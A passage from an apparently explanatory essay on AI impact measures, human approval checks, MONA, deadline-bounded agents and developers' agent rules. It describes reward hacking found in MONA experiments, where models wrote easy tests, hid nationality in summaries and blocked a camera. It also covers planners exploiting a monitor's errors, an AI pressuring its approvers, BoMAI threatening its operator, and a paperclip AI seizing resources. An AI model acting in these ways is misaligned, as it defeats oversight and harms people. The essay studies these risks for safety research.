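On the fourth view, no formula can determine which effects count because that depends on what people care about, so designers should stop looking for a value-free boundary and build human judgement into the system.

### Consequences that people want to allow

The main argument for this view is that when an AI succeeds, its success has further effects that nobody wants it to prevent. Suppose an AI's task is to paint every car pink. People will notice, and some will be upset. An AI that minimised every effect beyond the paint would have a reason to stop people from noticing, perhaps by damaging their eyesight. Similarly, if an AI cures cancer, the patients live, hospitals lose income and the population grows.

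Exempting everything that follows from the completed task would exempt too much. The exemption would cover the owners' surprise at their pink cars, but if the paint consisted of microscopic machines that kept copying themselves after the last car was pink, it would cover their spread too.

The size of an effect does not show whether people want it. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so a cure would change the world far more than a radiation leak that empties one town, but people want the cure.

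A more promising rule exempts only typical consequences, meaning those that most ways of doing the task would have. Almost any way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, but very few ways release self-copying machines. The rule handles both of the first two examples correctly without mentioning values, but it fails on others:

| Consequence | Typical of the task? | Do people want to allow it? |
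|---|---|---|
| Owners notice their pink cars | Yes | Yes |
| Self-copying paint spreads | No | No |
| Cured cancer patients live longer | Yes | Yes |
| A reactor leaks as it shuts down | Yes, if most shutdowns leak | No |
| A new cancer drug also cures arthritis | No | Yes |

Suppose there are 100 ways to shut down an old reactor, and 80 of them release some radioactivity. The rule would exempt the leak as a typical consequence, even though the operators would want the AI to look for one of the other 20 ways. In the cancer drug example, the rule would wrongly penalise an unexpected benefit. Designers could exempt typical consequences only when they are harmless, but then they would have to define harm, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

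Impact measures can still be useful despite these examples. For many tasks, people want to allow only a few further consequences, so designers could list those and penalise everything else. For a cancer cure, the list might include patients feeling better and more people being alive and using resources. This works less well when the task itself is momentous. An AI that prevented a global catastrophe would change almost everything that happened afterwards, and nobody could list those changes in advance.

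### Learning which changes matter

An AI could instead learn from people's judgements. Before changing something, it would predict whether a person would call the change a problem if asked. If the chance was too high, it would ask or not make the change. Designers would not need to define "important". A poor predictor could still be safe, because an AI that understood little about people would treat many changes as possible problems and avoid them.

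Supporters add that learning should work at least as well as a hand-written impact measure. Suppose the AI cannot learn what counts as an important change, but can learn what counts as a big one. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can give every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. If answering a question takes a person one minute, the AI should ask about every big change that would lose people more than 100 minutes if it turned out to be important. The AI therefore gets the benefit of an impact measure without anyone having to write one. Supporters also say that machine learning has a much better record than hand-written definitions, and that it fits the way developers already build AI systems.

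Sceptics doubt that such a predictor would remain reliable when a capable planner is choosing among plans. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A planner that considers ten harmful plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one that the predictor wrongly approves, while a planner that considers a million will find about 100. If harmful plans achieve more of the task, the second planner will tend to choose one of those 100, even though the predictor's error rate is the same in both cases.

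This weakens the argument about big changes. The 1 per cent figure holds for the kinds of change in the training examples, but not for changes a planner selected because the predictor rated them safe. Supporters accept that the hard case is the move from a weak agent with clumsy plans to a smarter one whose plans may be designed to look low-impact, but they doubt that a hand-written measure would handle that move any better.

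Sceptics answer that people would at least understand a hand-written measure. If "low impact" has a simple core, researchers who found it could work out how an AI would treat options that nobody had tested. With a trained predictor, they would know only that it agreed with people on past examples. It might have learned some peculiar concept that fails in unusual cases, much as an image classifier can mistake a pattern of static for an object. Sceptics also expect designers to deliberately limit the intelligence of early powerful systems, which means those systems may not learn every concept they need.

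Each side could be right about the other's weakness. Every formula described so far relies on somebody's judgement about what matters, which supports the claim that low impact has no clean definition. But that doesn't make learned judgements reliable under heavy optimisation. The remaining proposals try to reduce the problem by controlling where the judgement enters and what the planner can do with it.

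### Asking about the largest effects first

An impact measure may be more useful for sorting effects than for limiting them. The AI would list the consequences of its plan from largest to smallest, and operators would approve or reject them in that order. The operators would judge which changes are good or bad, so the measure would only have to place every effect they would consider large near the top of the list.

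The operators' time limits how far down the AI's list of effects they can check. Suppose ten checkers can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without becoming careless, for a total of 440 effects a day. If a catastrophic effect is 1,000th on the list, they will not reach it until the third day, and then only if the AI waits and sends them nothing else. If the AI starts work after one day of checks, no one will have checked the catastrophic effect in time to stop it, even though the AI had listed it.

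How serious this is depends on how well the AI can tell important effects from unimportant ones. Ranking effects by size alone would put the fall in hospital incomes far above a few grams of a deadly toxin. Ranking them by the predicted chance that people would object might put the toxin first, but the doubts about learned predictors would apply again. Sceptics expect any check sensitive enough to catch disasters to also produce a huge number of false alarms, because a limited AI will not know enough to rule them out.

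Operators could also leave some decisions until after work has begun. An *abortable plan* is one that people can stop halfway with little lasting impact. For example, an AI following such a plan to paint a car with self-copying machines would give every machine an off-switch, because stopping the AI alone would not stop the machines. Being able to stop the work would let people judge effects they had not foreseen, as long as those effects became visible before they were irreversible.

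### A questioner that never plans

Another proposal assigns planning and checking to separate systems. The planner works on a short task and considers only the results of that task. The checker then looks at the finished plan and answers only yes or no to a question such as "Does this one-day plan have effects over the next year?" A yes alerts the operators. The planner never uses the answers to improve its plans.

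This separation allows the questioner to be more capable than the planner. An AI that looks a year ahead while choosing actions could find ways to influence that year, but it has much less opportunity to do so if it looks ahead only to answer yes or no. A second questioner could ask which effects would follow however the task was done. For the old reactor, the operators could then learn whether a leak was unavoidable or the planner had picked a bad method.

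If the planner could use the answers, it would in effect search for the questioner's mistakes. Suppose the questioner misses 1 per cent of harmful plans. A single harmful plan then has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If the planner can keep submitting different harmful plans until one passes, and the questioner's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 attempts is

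1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

People can create the same problem by accident. If operators respond to every alarm by asking the planner for another plan, they select for plans that raise no alarm, even though no information passes directly from the questioner to the planner. It would be safer to find out why the first plan raised an alarm before requesting a second.

The questioner also has to be a different program from the planner's own safety checks. If both used the same method, a plan that exploited an error in one would pass the other too.

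### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

A planner that ignores everything after its current task may be safe but is not very useful, because many good actions help only later. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method meant to keep the benefits of foresight without training the agent to look ahead. It rewards the agent for immediate results and an overseer's approval.

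An ordinary reinforcement learner judges an action at step t by the rewards that follow it:

ordinary score = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval of the action, Aₜ:

MONA score = rₜ + Aₜ.

Suppose the broomstick has two steps in which to fill the cauldron. It can carry a small bucket twice, spend the first step fetching a larger bucket, or spend it fetching a key that opens a sluice gate. The overseer understands why a larger bucket would help, but sees no good reason to fetch the key:

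| First action | Reward now | Reward next step | Approval | Ordinary score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the small bucket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch the larger bucket | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fetch the key | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary learner fetches the key and floods the workshop, while the MONA agent fetches the larger bucket. Fetching the bucket still has a delayed benefit, but the agent does it only because the overseer could see where it was likely to lead. The overseer only has to withhold approval for fetching the key, and does not have to recognise it as part of a plot.

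Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an agent could combine several steps to earn reward in a way its designers did not want. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded it for making the tests too easy. In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then used the summary to reach a decision, under a reward biased by the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training led it to hide information about nationality in the summary. The third was a gridworld in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view and keep pushing.

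In all three settings, ordinary training produced the unwanted strategy, and MONA avoided it without anyone detecting the strategy or telling the agent it was wrong. The tests are small, with only two steps in the language-model settings, and the researchers built them to contain exactly the kind of multi-step tricks that MONA is meant to prevent. The results support the mechanism but do not show how well people could judge the steps of a long project.

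The method sacrifices some ability. An ordinary learner can discover a long strategy that no person would have thought of, because it receives a reward when the strategy works. A MONA agent can learn such a strategy only if the overseer recognises the early steps as promising. Better overseers reduce this loss, but their foresight still limits the agent's.

The overseer has to judge each action by predicting its results, without seeing how it turned out. Seeing the outcome could improve the overseer's judgement, but it would also let later rewards influence the agent again. If the approval for fetching the key depended on how full the cauldron was afterwards, the agent would have a reason to fetch the key.

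MONA also does not address harm that takes a single step. If the key were already in the lock, opening the gate would earn 10 points immediately, and the agent would open it unless the overseer's disapproval reduced its reward by more than that.

### The rules that developers write

Developers of AI agents express much of this judgement in ordinary language. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025 to its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A model should act within a scope agreed with the user, much as a consultant works under a contract that lists the permitted tasks and costs, and it should control and communicate its side effects.

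The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says the scope must settle which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause for approval. The model may not go beyond the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If it cannot finish the task, or if a broader scope would help substantially, it must ask. Any other agents the model uses must work under the same limits, including the shutdown timer, and obey later requests to stop. The Spec prohibits high-risk activities such as hacking, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification unless instructions explicitly authorise them.

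Under the principle on side effects, the model should keep its actions in proportion to the task and minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", but the principle contains no measure of impact. Examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and gaining wider access to data. The model should also avoid bad surprises, which the Spec defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have intended. This definition explicitly depends on values, because the model has to judge what is negative and what the user intended.

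For example, a user might ask the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of promotional emails. A model that starts deleting immediately breaks the rule. OpenAI wants it to first show the user a list of newsletters and suggest archiving the promotional emails so the user can recover them. Before any irreversible step, the model should also try to limit the damage from a failure or sudden shutdown, such as by making a backup or doing a trial run. These precautions serve the same purpose as an abortable plan.

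OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. The new version is organised around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Like measures of predictable impact, the word "foreseeable" excludes accidents such as the breakfast that swings an election.

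The new version also changes who can set the limit. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Previously, it was a root-level principle that nobody could override during a conversation. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Models must still treat their side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Under a new note, they should also not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

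Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes is relevant to the dispute about learned judgements. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. The model can therefore warn a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have made. By that standard, a model that predicts an objection has good reason to ask, but it should not take predicted approval as permission.

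Anthropic gives its Claude models a document called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference matters for bounded effects because developers can write rules that specify which actions require permission, whereas a model relying on good character has to decide for itself when to ask.

OpenAI also gives users some control through product design. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that take on continuing responsibilities. Users give them goals, define what they may do on their own and can add custom rules. A separate check takes place before dots act, which resembles the separate questioner. An always-on agent has no single task whose completion could serve as a deadline, so limiting it depends more on permissions and checks. How often trained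 models keep to such limits is a separate question.

### What people can and cannot judge

Asking people takes time. If an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task and each question takes 30 seconds to answer, asking about every action takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. Asking about only one action in twenty takes five minutes, but then the agent has to decide which actions to ask about.

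Asking users too many questions also makes their answers less reliable. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they could start confirming everything automatically. If only one request in 100 should be refused, a person who always clicks "approve" is right 99 times in 100, so they have little reason to read each request carefully and will approve the one the check was meant to stop.

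Designers who leave the boundary to human judgement still have to choose whose judgement to use, because the people consulted may not be the people affected. A user who lives elsewhere might approve a plan that empties the village well. Under the October 2025 Spec, models should prefer approaches that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users, but users can't give approval on behalf of non-users.

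An AI that needs approval may also have an incentive to influence its approvers. If operators can exempt consequences from an impact penalty, an AI that plans across several tasks gains by persuading them to exempt more, or to give it tasks with less impact. MONA weakens this incentive for later steps, but not for the current one.

Human judgement is weakest for effects in the distant future. Engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930 because the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. An AI that proposed CFCs in 1930 and asked for approval would probably have received it. An AI trained on people's judgements at the time would have predicted the same approval, and a MONA overseer would have rewarded the proposal. A separate questioner could have warned the people it advised, but only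 if it understood upper-atmosphere chemistry better than they did, and they would then have had to decide whether to believe it.

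## Would an AI indifferent to what follows its deadline cause lasting harm?

A 1pm deadline excludes everything after 1pm from the broomstick's objective, including any damage that appears then. Supporters say this makes the agent safe, because it has no reason to seize a future from which it gains nothing. Critics reply that the agent also has no reason to protect that future. Both points are correct, and the dispute is about how often an agent could do better before its deadline by causing harm after it.

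### Damage that arrives too late to count

Critics of time limits imagine that the agent that has to produce a new machine part as soon as possible might do something worse than threaten the supplier's staff. It might invent microscopic machines that copy themselves and assemble the part by that evening. The agent's score doesn't depend on whether the machines are toxic or keep copying themselves once the part exists, and making them harmless or giving them an off-switch would take extra time.

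Another example is an agent that has to complete a skyscraper by a certain date. Inspectors approve the building on the last day, and it collapses the next morning. If weak concrete is cheaper and the inspectors can't detect the flaw, the agent has a reason to use it. Designers can't easily fix this by requiring the building to stand for fifty years, because nobody can observe that before the deadline. The score would have to depend on an accurate prediction of whether the building will last.

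### A choice between two plans

Suppose an agent has two plans, with the following values:

| | Value by the deadline | Harm after the deadline | Total for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Plan B | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The agent compares 10 with 9 and picks plan A. It would make the same comparison if the later harm were a million instead of 100. Even a tiny advantage is enough, since the agent would also pick plan A if plan B were worth 9.999.

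Giving the later harm even a little weight changes the result. If the agent counts a fraction w of it, plan A is worth 10 − 100w, which is less than 9 once w is above 0.01. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.99 gives anything in the next 458 steps more weight than that, so it would reject plan A if the harm arrived within that time. An agent with a sharp deadline gives no weight to harm that arrives even one step after the deadline.

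### Indifference is not hostility

The agent in this example picks plan A for the extra point, not for the harm, and would pick plan B if plan B were worth 11. An agent that is indifferent to the future therefore has a reason to harm it only when the harm helps raise its score or when avoiding the harm would lower its score. If two plans score the same, the agent has no reason to prefer or avoid the harmful one.

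How reassuring this indifference is depends on whether harmful plans tend to score well. Suppose ten out of 1,000 plans cause lasting harm. If harm is unrelated to score, the best plan has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, like any plan picked at random. But precautions usually take time, so skipping them can raise a plan's score. If this puts all ten harmful plans somewhere among the best twenty, the top plan has about a 50 per cent chance of being harmful.

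Simple planners already leave problems behind in this way. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a simulated robot that receives one block-moving task at a time. A planner that considered only the current task put a spare block on the blue region, which the next task needed, so the robot then needed an extra step to move it. A planner that also estimated the effort of future tasks put the block somewhere else, which took slightly more effort at first. The first planner got in the way of the next task without aiming to, because it had no reason to keep the region clear.

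Supporters of deadlines also argue that little can go wrong in a short time, since a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry can't invent self-copying machines. This is a good argument about harms that need long preparation, but some harms take much less time to start than to finish. The broomstick can open a sluice gate in a second, and a program can delete an archive or publish a dangerous file almost as quickly.

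Deadlines also remove the agent's reason to defend the damage it leaves behind. An agent with a bad goal might poison a river and then stop people from cleaning it. If the agent had a deadline, it might still poison the river, but it would gain nothing by obstructing the clean-up after its time ran out. Deadlines are therefore much more useful against harms that people can repair than against irreversible ones.

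### A threat with no reason to withdraw it

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* considers the possibility that BoMAI, the learner in the sealed room, demands a high reward and threatens to damage the outside world if the operator refuses. A human blackmailer has to live in the world afterwards, so he has some reason to call off the damage once he has been paid. BoMAI would have no such reason because it is indifferent to what happens after its deadline, so giving it the reward would not make the operator safe.

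The paper replies that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. The operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing, so it would hardly be credible. The paper adds that if BoMAI did try to threaten the operator, an existential catastrophe would probably not be its most believable option.

Doing nothing works well against an open threat, but less well if the operator does not realise that BoMAI's advice is harmful, because he came intending to use its advice. This defence also depends on the agent being confined to the room. An agent with internet access and a deadline tomorrow could arrange the damage before making its demand, and doing nothing would then no longer help.

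BoMAI's indifference to later episodes can also help operators judge its answers. BoMAI gets its reward for a convincing answer, which might be wrong, much as the inspectors might approve a weak skyscraper. In the next episode, operators can ask for the best argument that the earlier proposal will fail. BoMAI no longer gains anything from defending that proposal, so it has a reason to expose the flaw. The paper suggests repeating this until the operators become good judges of the proposals. This only works if they check a proposal before carrying it out, so it would not help with a skyscraper that had already been built.

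### Why a shorter deadline can first make things worse

Some alignment researchers argue that shortening an AI's deadline can first increase the danger and then reduce it. They consider an agent that shares people's values and looks far ahead. If its designers shorten its horizon, it starts to increase prosperity now by sacrificing resources that people will need later. If they keep shortening it, the agent eventually has too little time to do much damage, and people can control it more easily.

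Suppose a broomstick cares about the village as well as the cauldron. By digging for two days, it could tap the water under the village and fill the cauldron much faster, but the village well would run dry a year later. Its behaviour depends on the deadline:

| Deadline | Time to dig? | Does the dry well count? | What the broomstick does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Yes | Yes | Leaves the groundwater alone |
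| One month | Yes | No | Digs |
| One hour | No | No | Carries buckets |

In this example, the dangerous deadlines lie between two days, the time needed to set the harm in motion, and a year, the time the harm takes to appear. A more capable broomstick might finish digging in ten minutes, which would make a one-hour deadline dangerous too. The shortest dangerous deadline therefore gets shorter as agents improve. Researchers who make this argument think that an extremely capable AI could do a lot of damage within hours, and that even a deadline of a few seconds might not be safe.

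The argument that shortening the deadline makes things worse applies only if the agent shares people's values. A broomstick that never cared about the village would dig whether it had ten years or a month. With that broomstick, a shorter deadline is never worse in this example, and an hour is clearly better. Whether designers should worry about shortening the deadline therefore depends on how far they trust the agent's values, and designers who trusted them completely would have little reason to set a deadline.

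### When a person has to pay the agent's debts

Companies with limited liability sometimes take gambles that their creditors end up paying for. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study AI agents in a similar position. Each agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the agent stops when the budget reaches zero. If it has a budget of b and an outcome with reward R occurs, the agent counts only

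max(−b, R).

If an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, it counts only 10 of that loss, and the person who employed it has to bear the other 90.

One of their examples is an assistant talking to a user with limited patience. The budget is the user's satisfaction, which currently stands at 10, and the assistant has one reply left:

| Reply | Possible rewards | True average | Average the agent counts |
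|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent picks the extreme one. It does so without being designed to seek risk, because it maximises its expected reward and most of the worst loss falls outside its calculation, as does the harm from plan A.

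Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's attitude to risk depends on its budget and on how many rounds are left. An agent with a small budget tends to gamble when few rounds are left. When many are left, it tends to pick whichever action lets it keep playing, even if another has a higher average reward. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest true average reward. In one of their examples, the agent stopped choosing the risky action only when the number of rounds grew from 100 to 200.

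A bigger penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help, because the agent would still count only −10 if the penalty rose from −100 to −1,000. Designers can instead raise the reward for a safe alternative. In this example, an extra reward of more than 8 for a neutral outcome would make the agent ask for more detail. But this works only if some action cannot lead to the bad outcome, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that there may be no such action.

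These results support the claim that a shorter horizon can make an agent more reckless, but not that an even shorter one makes it controllable. The assistant gambles when it has only one reply left, and an extreme answer takes only one step. A very short deadline restrains an agent only if serious harm takes longer than that to set in motion.

The researchers also tested five language models on a small game. A player starts with $1 and picks one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game stops if the player runs out of money. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold when the prompt allowed them as much time to think as they needed, but silver when it required a quick answer. The two models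 without extended reasoning still chose silver.

If the player never has to pay debts, gold is the right choice in the three-round game. Playing gold first and then choosing the best coin each round leaves an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. But if someone else had to cover the debts, the gold strategy would leave the two of them with a combined average of only $1.25, while playing silver three times would guarantee $4.

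This test is weak evidence about how AI agents treat people. The prompt did not mention anyone who would have to pay, and it left unclear whether the player owed the rest of a lost bet. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 assumed that the loss stopped at zero, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet described a losing player as having −$9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as a qualitative illustration, not a statistical result. The most interesting finding is that more thinking led to more gambling, since a model has to work out the consequences of the stopping rule before it can exploit it. Their theory also assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities and manages only one resource.

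### Asking whether the world is OK

One way to make an agent care about what it leaves behind is to add a verdict on the state of the world at the deadline. Where an agent chooses its own finishing time T and pays a price λ for each second, the objective becomes

U(T) − λT + P(the AI is off and the world is OK at time T).

The proposal defines the world as "OK" if people from the time when the AI started, seeing the world at time T, would agree that the AI and any agents it has created are off, and that the world is not significantly worse, or in greater danger, than when the AI started. Because the judges are people as they were at the start, the AI can't influence their verdict by persuading or drugging anyone later, except by changing what the judges would see.

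Let q be the chance that the judges would notice the danger in plan A, and let W be the number of points the verdict is worth. Plan A then scores 10 + W(1 − q) and plan B scores 9 + W. The agent picks plan B if

W × q > 1.

With W = 10, the judges' chance of noticing the danger, q, must be above 10 per cent. With W = 1,000, it only has to be above 0.1 per cent. But if they cannot see the problem at all, as with the skyscraper, q is zero and no value of W helps.

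One reply is that deceiving the judges takes time, so an agent in a hurry may find an honest plan easier. This is plausible where the agent would have to work to hide the danger. It doesn't apply to the skyscraper, because the flaw is invisible anyway and avoiding it takes extra work.

Some dangers are also hard to recognise even with a complete view of the world. Critics imagine an AI that alters physics data, leading scientists years later to run an experiment they believe is safe but that causes a catastrophe. At the deadline, nothing has been destroyed and no one has been hurt. To give the right verdict, the judges would have to notice the altered data, understand the physics and predict what the scientists would do.

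### Rewarding an agent for leaving future tasks possible

Another method replaces the judge with a calculation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the agent's task as the first of two. The agent does not know what the second will be, and it has to start from whatever state it leaves behind. At the end of the current task it receives a bonus of

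β × Σ F(i) × γ^N(i),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Impossible tasks add nothing. Each future task is simply to reach a particular state of the world, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Designers therefore do not have to say which changes are harmful.

Suppose there are four equally likely future tasks, each taking ten steps, and plan A makes one of them impossible. With γ = 0.99 and β = 10, the bonus is about 6.8 for plan A and 9.0 for plan B. The totals are 16.8 and 18.0, so the agent picks plan B, whereas it would have picked plan A without the bonus.

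The bonus also gives the agent a new reason to interfere. In the sushi game, a customer who eats the dish rules out every future task that involves it, so the agent gains by taking it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues use inaction from the start as the baseline. The agent earns the reward for a future task only when an imaginary copy that had done nothing could also have reached the goal, so γ^N(i) becomes

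γ^max(N(i), N′(i)),

where N′(i) is the number of steps the copy would need. If the copy could never reach the goal, because the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent gains nothing by saving it.

They tested this in the sushi game and in other small gridworlds, where the agent has to get past a vase, a box, or two boxes that stand between it and two coins. The table gives the average number of times per round that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect:

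| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the bonus exactly, which is possible only in tiny worlds. The exact method ran out of memory in a version with three boxes. Estimating the bonus with a neural network still reduced side effects, but much less reliably than calculating it exactly. Agents that used the estimate caused 1.04 side effects per round with three boxes, compared with 3 for agents with no bonus, and 0.53 with two boxes.

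Krakovna and colleagues prove that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere in a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results. Removing it is harder in a random world. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should let this happen if it would have happened anyway and avoid breaking the vase itself otherwise, so it has to know which case it is in. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it elsewhere.

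The bonus also gives more weight to the near future. With γ = 0.99, a task 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. The agent no longer has a sharp deadline, but it still has little reason to prevent damage that affects only distant tasks.

### Ending in a state that can stay safe

Robotics engineers have a more exact answer to the problem of planning with a limited horizon. In *model predictive control*, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again. The plan doesn't cover what happens after its last step, so a carelessly designed controller can fail soon afterward.

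Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, illustrates this with a robot heading towards a wall. If it travels at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most u, it needs a distance of

v² / (2u)

to stop. At 10 metres a second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. Now suppose the controller plans half a second ahead and the robot is 14 metres from the wall. A plan to continue at full speed ends 9 metres from the wall. The plan contains no collision, but at its end a collision is already unavoidable.

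A *terminal condition* rules out this plan. It requires the last planned state to belong to a safe set, which here contains the states where the robot has enough room to brake. The set must be *control-invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, some action keeps the robot in the set. Safety then carries over from one plan to the next:

1. The controller finds a plan that ends in the safe set, and carries out the first step.
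2. It can reuse the remaining steps as the start of its next plan.
3. Because the old plan ended in the safe set, there is an action that stays in the set. Adding this action gives a complete new plan that also ends there.
4. The same argument applies at every later step, so the controller never runs out of safe plans.

A controller that looks only half a second ahead can therefore keep a robot safe indefinitely. The argument assumes no disturbances and no errors in the controller's model, as *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) makes explicit. The controller also needs to start with a safe plan. If obstacles move or the robot discovers new ones, the safe set changes between plans, and the successive sets then have to be compatible, as Derajić explains.

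The hard part is finding the safe set, which for most robots is too complicated to calculate exactly. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, warn that a controller using an approximation can lose every guarantee. The states in which the robot is at rest are an easy safe set to identify, because a robot that has stopped can usually stay stopped. But requiring every plan to end at rest makes the robot slow. In the wall example, the robot could never go faster than 2.5 metres a second, because it could not stop within half a second from any higher speed. A long enough horizon can also keep a robot safe, but engineers generally do not know how long it has to be.

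Lunardi and colleagues relax the requirement by letting the robot leave the set for a few steps, provided it can return. In simulations of a six-jointed robot arm, their controllers broke fewer safety constraints than existing methods and followed the intended path about as well. This makes terminal conditions more practical for machines with well-understood physics, but it does not show what the safe set for a village or a planet would be.

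An agent with a deadline also differs from these controllers because it stops acting. A robot 12 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 metres a second is in the safe set only because its controller can still brake. If the controller switches off at the deadline, the robot crashes. An AI that shuts down therefore has to leave the world in a state that stays safe without it, or that people can keep safe. Leaving behind self-copying machines that only the AI could stop would fail this condition, even if it could have stopped them easily.

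### Whether the remedies restore a motive to control the future

All of these remedies bring the period after the deadline back into the objective. The verdict on the world relies on a judge's expectations about that period, the future-task bonus on a value placed on later tasks, and a terminal condition on a model of how the final state could develop. The deadline was meant to remove the AI's motive to control the future, so designers have to check whether a remedy restores that motive.

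The answer depends on whether the agent gains by making the future better than it would otherwise have been. Suppose that if the broomstick does nothing, the village has a 90 per cent chance of having enough water next year. If the broomstick fences off the stream and locks up the farmer who might divert it, the chance rises to 99 per cent. In a drought, the same measures raise it from 70 to 95 per cent. The broomstick's gain from taking control depends on how designers score the village's water supply:

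| Scoring rule | Normal year | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points × the chance of enough water | 9 | 25 |
| 100 points if the chance is at least 90 per cent | 0 | 100 |
| 100 points × the chance, but never more than for doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule that rewards every improvement, the broomstick locks up the farmer even in a normal year. The future-task bonus without the comparison works this way, because an agent with more control can reach more goals. The verdict on the world does too. Judges need only find that things are no worse than before, but the verdict adds the *probability* that they would approve, and the agent can usually raise that probability a little further.

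A pass/fail condition gives the agent no reason to intervene when the world would meet the condition anyway. Terminal conditions are pass/fail, since a state is either in the safe set or outside it. But if the world would otherwise fail the condition, the agent can meet it only by intervening, and a strict condition would require it to do so by whatever means it has.

Capping the score at the level it would reach if the agent did nothing avoids both problems, which is why Krakovna and colleagues compare their agent with an inactive copy. The broomstick then gains nothing by locking up the farmer, but still loses points if it drains the well. However, the agent has to forecast what would have happened without it, and nobody knows how to make the comparison properly in a random world.

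The deadline still helps somewhat even where the broomstick again has a motive to take control. The broomstick has to take control before 1pm, and it gets no reward for keeping it afterwards. The deadline protects people less if the broomstick can leave behind a successor agent to guard the stream.

Designers can also leave the later future out of the agent's objective and have a separate questioner check finished plans for later effects. The agent then has no motive to control next year's water. But it will propose plan A whenever plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 9, and people will have to recognise the danger and reject the plan every time.

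## Does a bounded objective produce bounded behaviour?

An agent that ignores the future may damage it. Critics argue that a capable agent may also fail to stop once its task is done, even if designers have given it exactly the bounded objective they intended. They think it could still work without limit, or act for the sake of events after its deadline.

### An agent that can never be sure

*Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his argument about an AI whose only goal is to make at least one million paperclips. Once the AI seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer of it than by stopping, because it might have miscounted or its memory of making them might be false. It could count the paperclips again, inspect each one, and eventually turn much of the planet into computers that search for mistakes.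 Asking for exactly a million stops the AI from making spares but not from recounting. Accepting anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help either, because the AI still can't be certain that it has hit the target.

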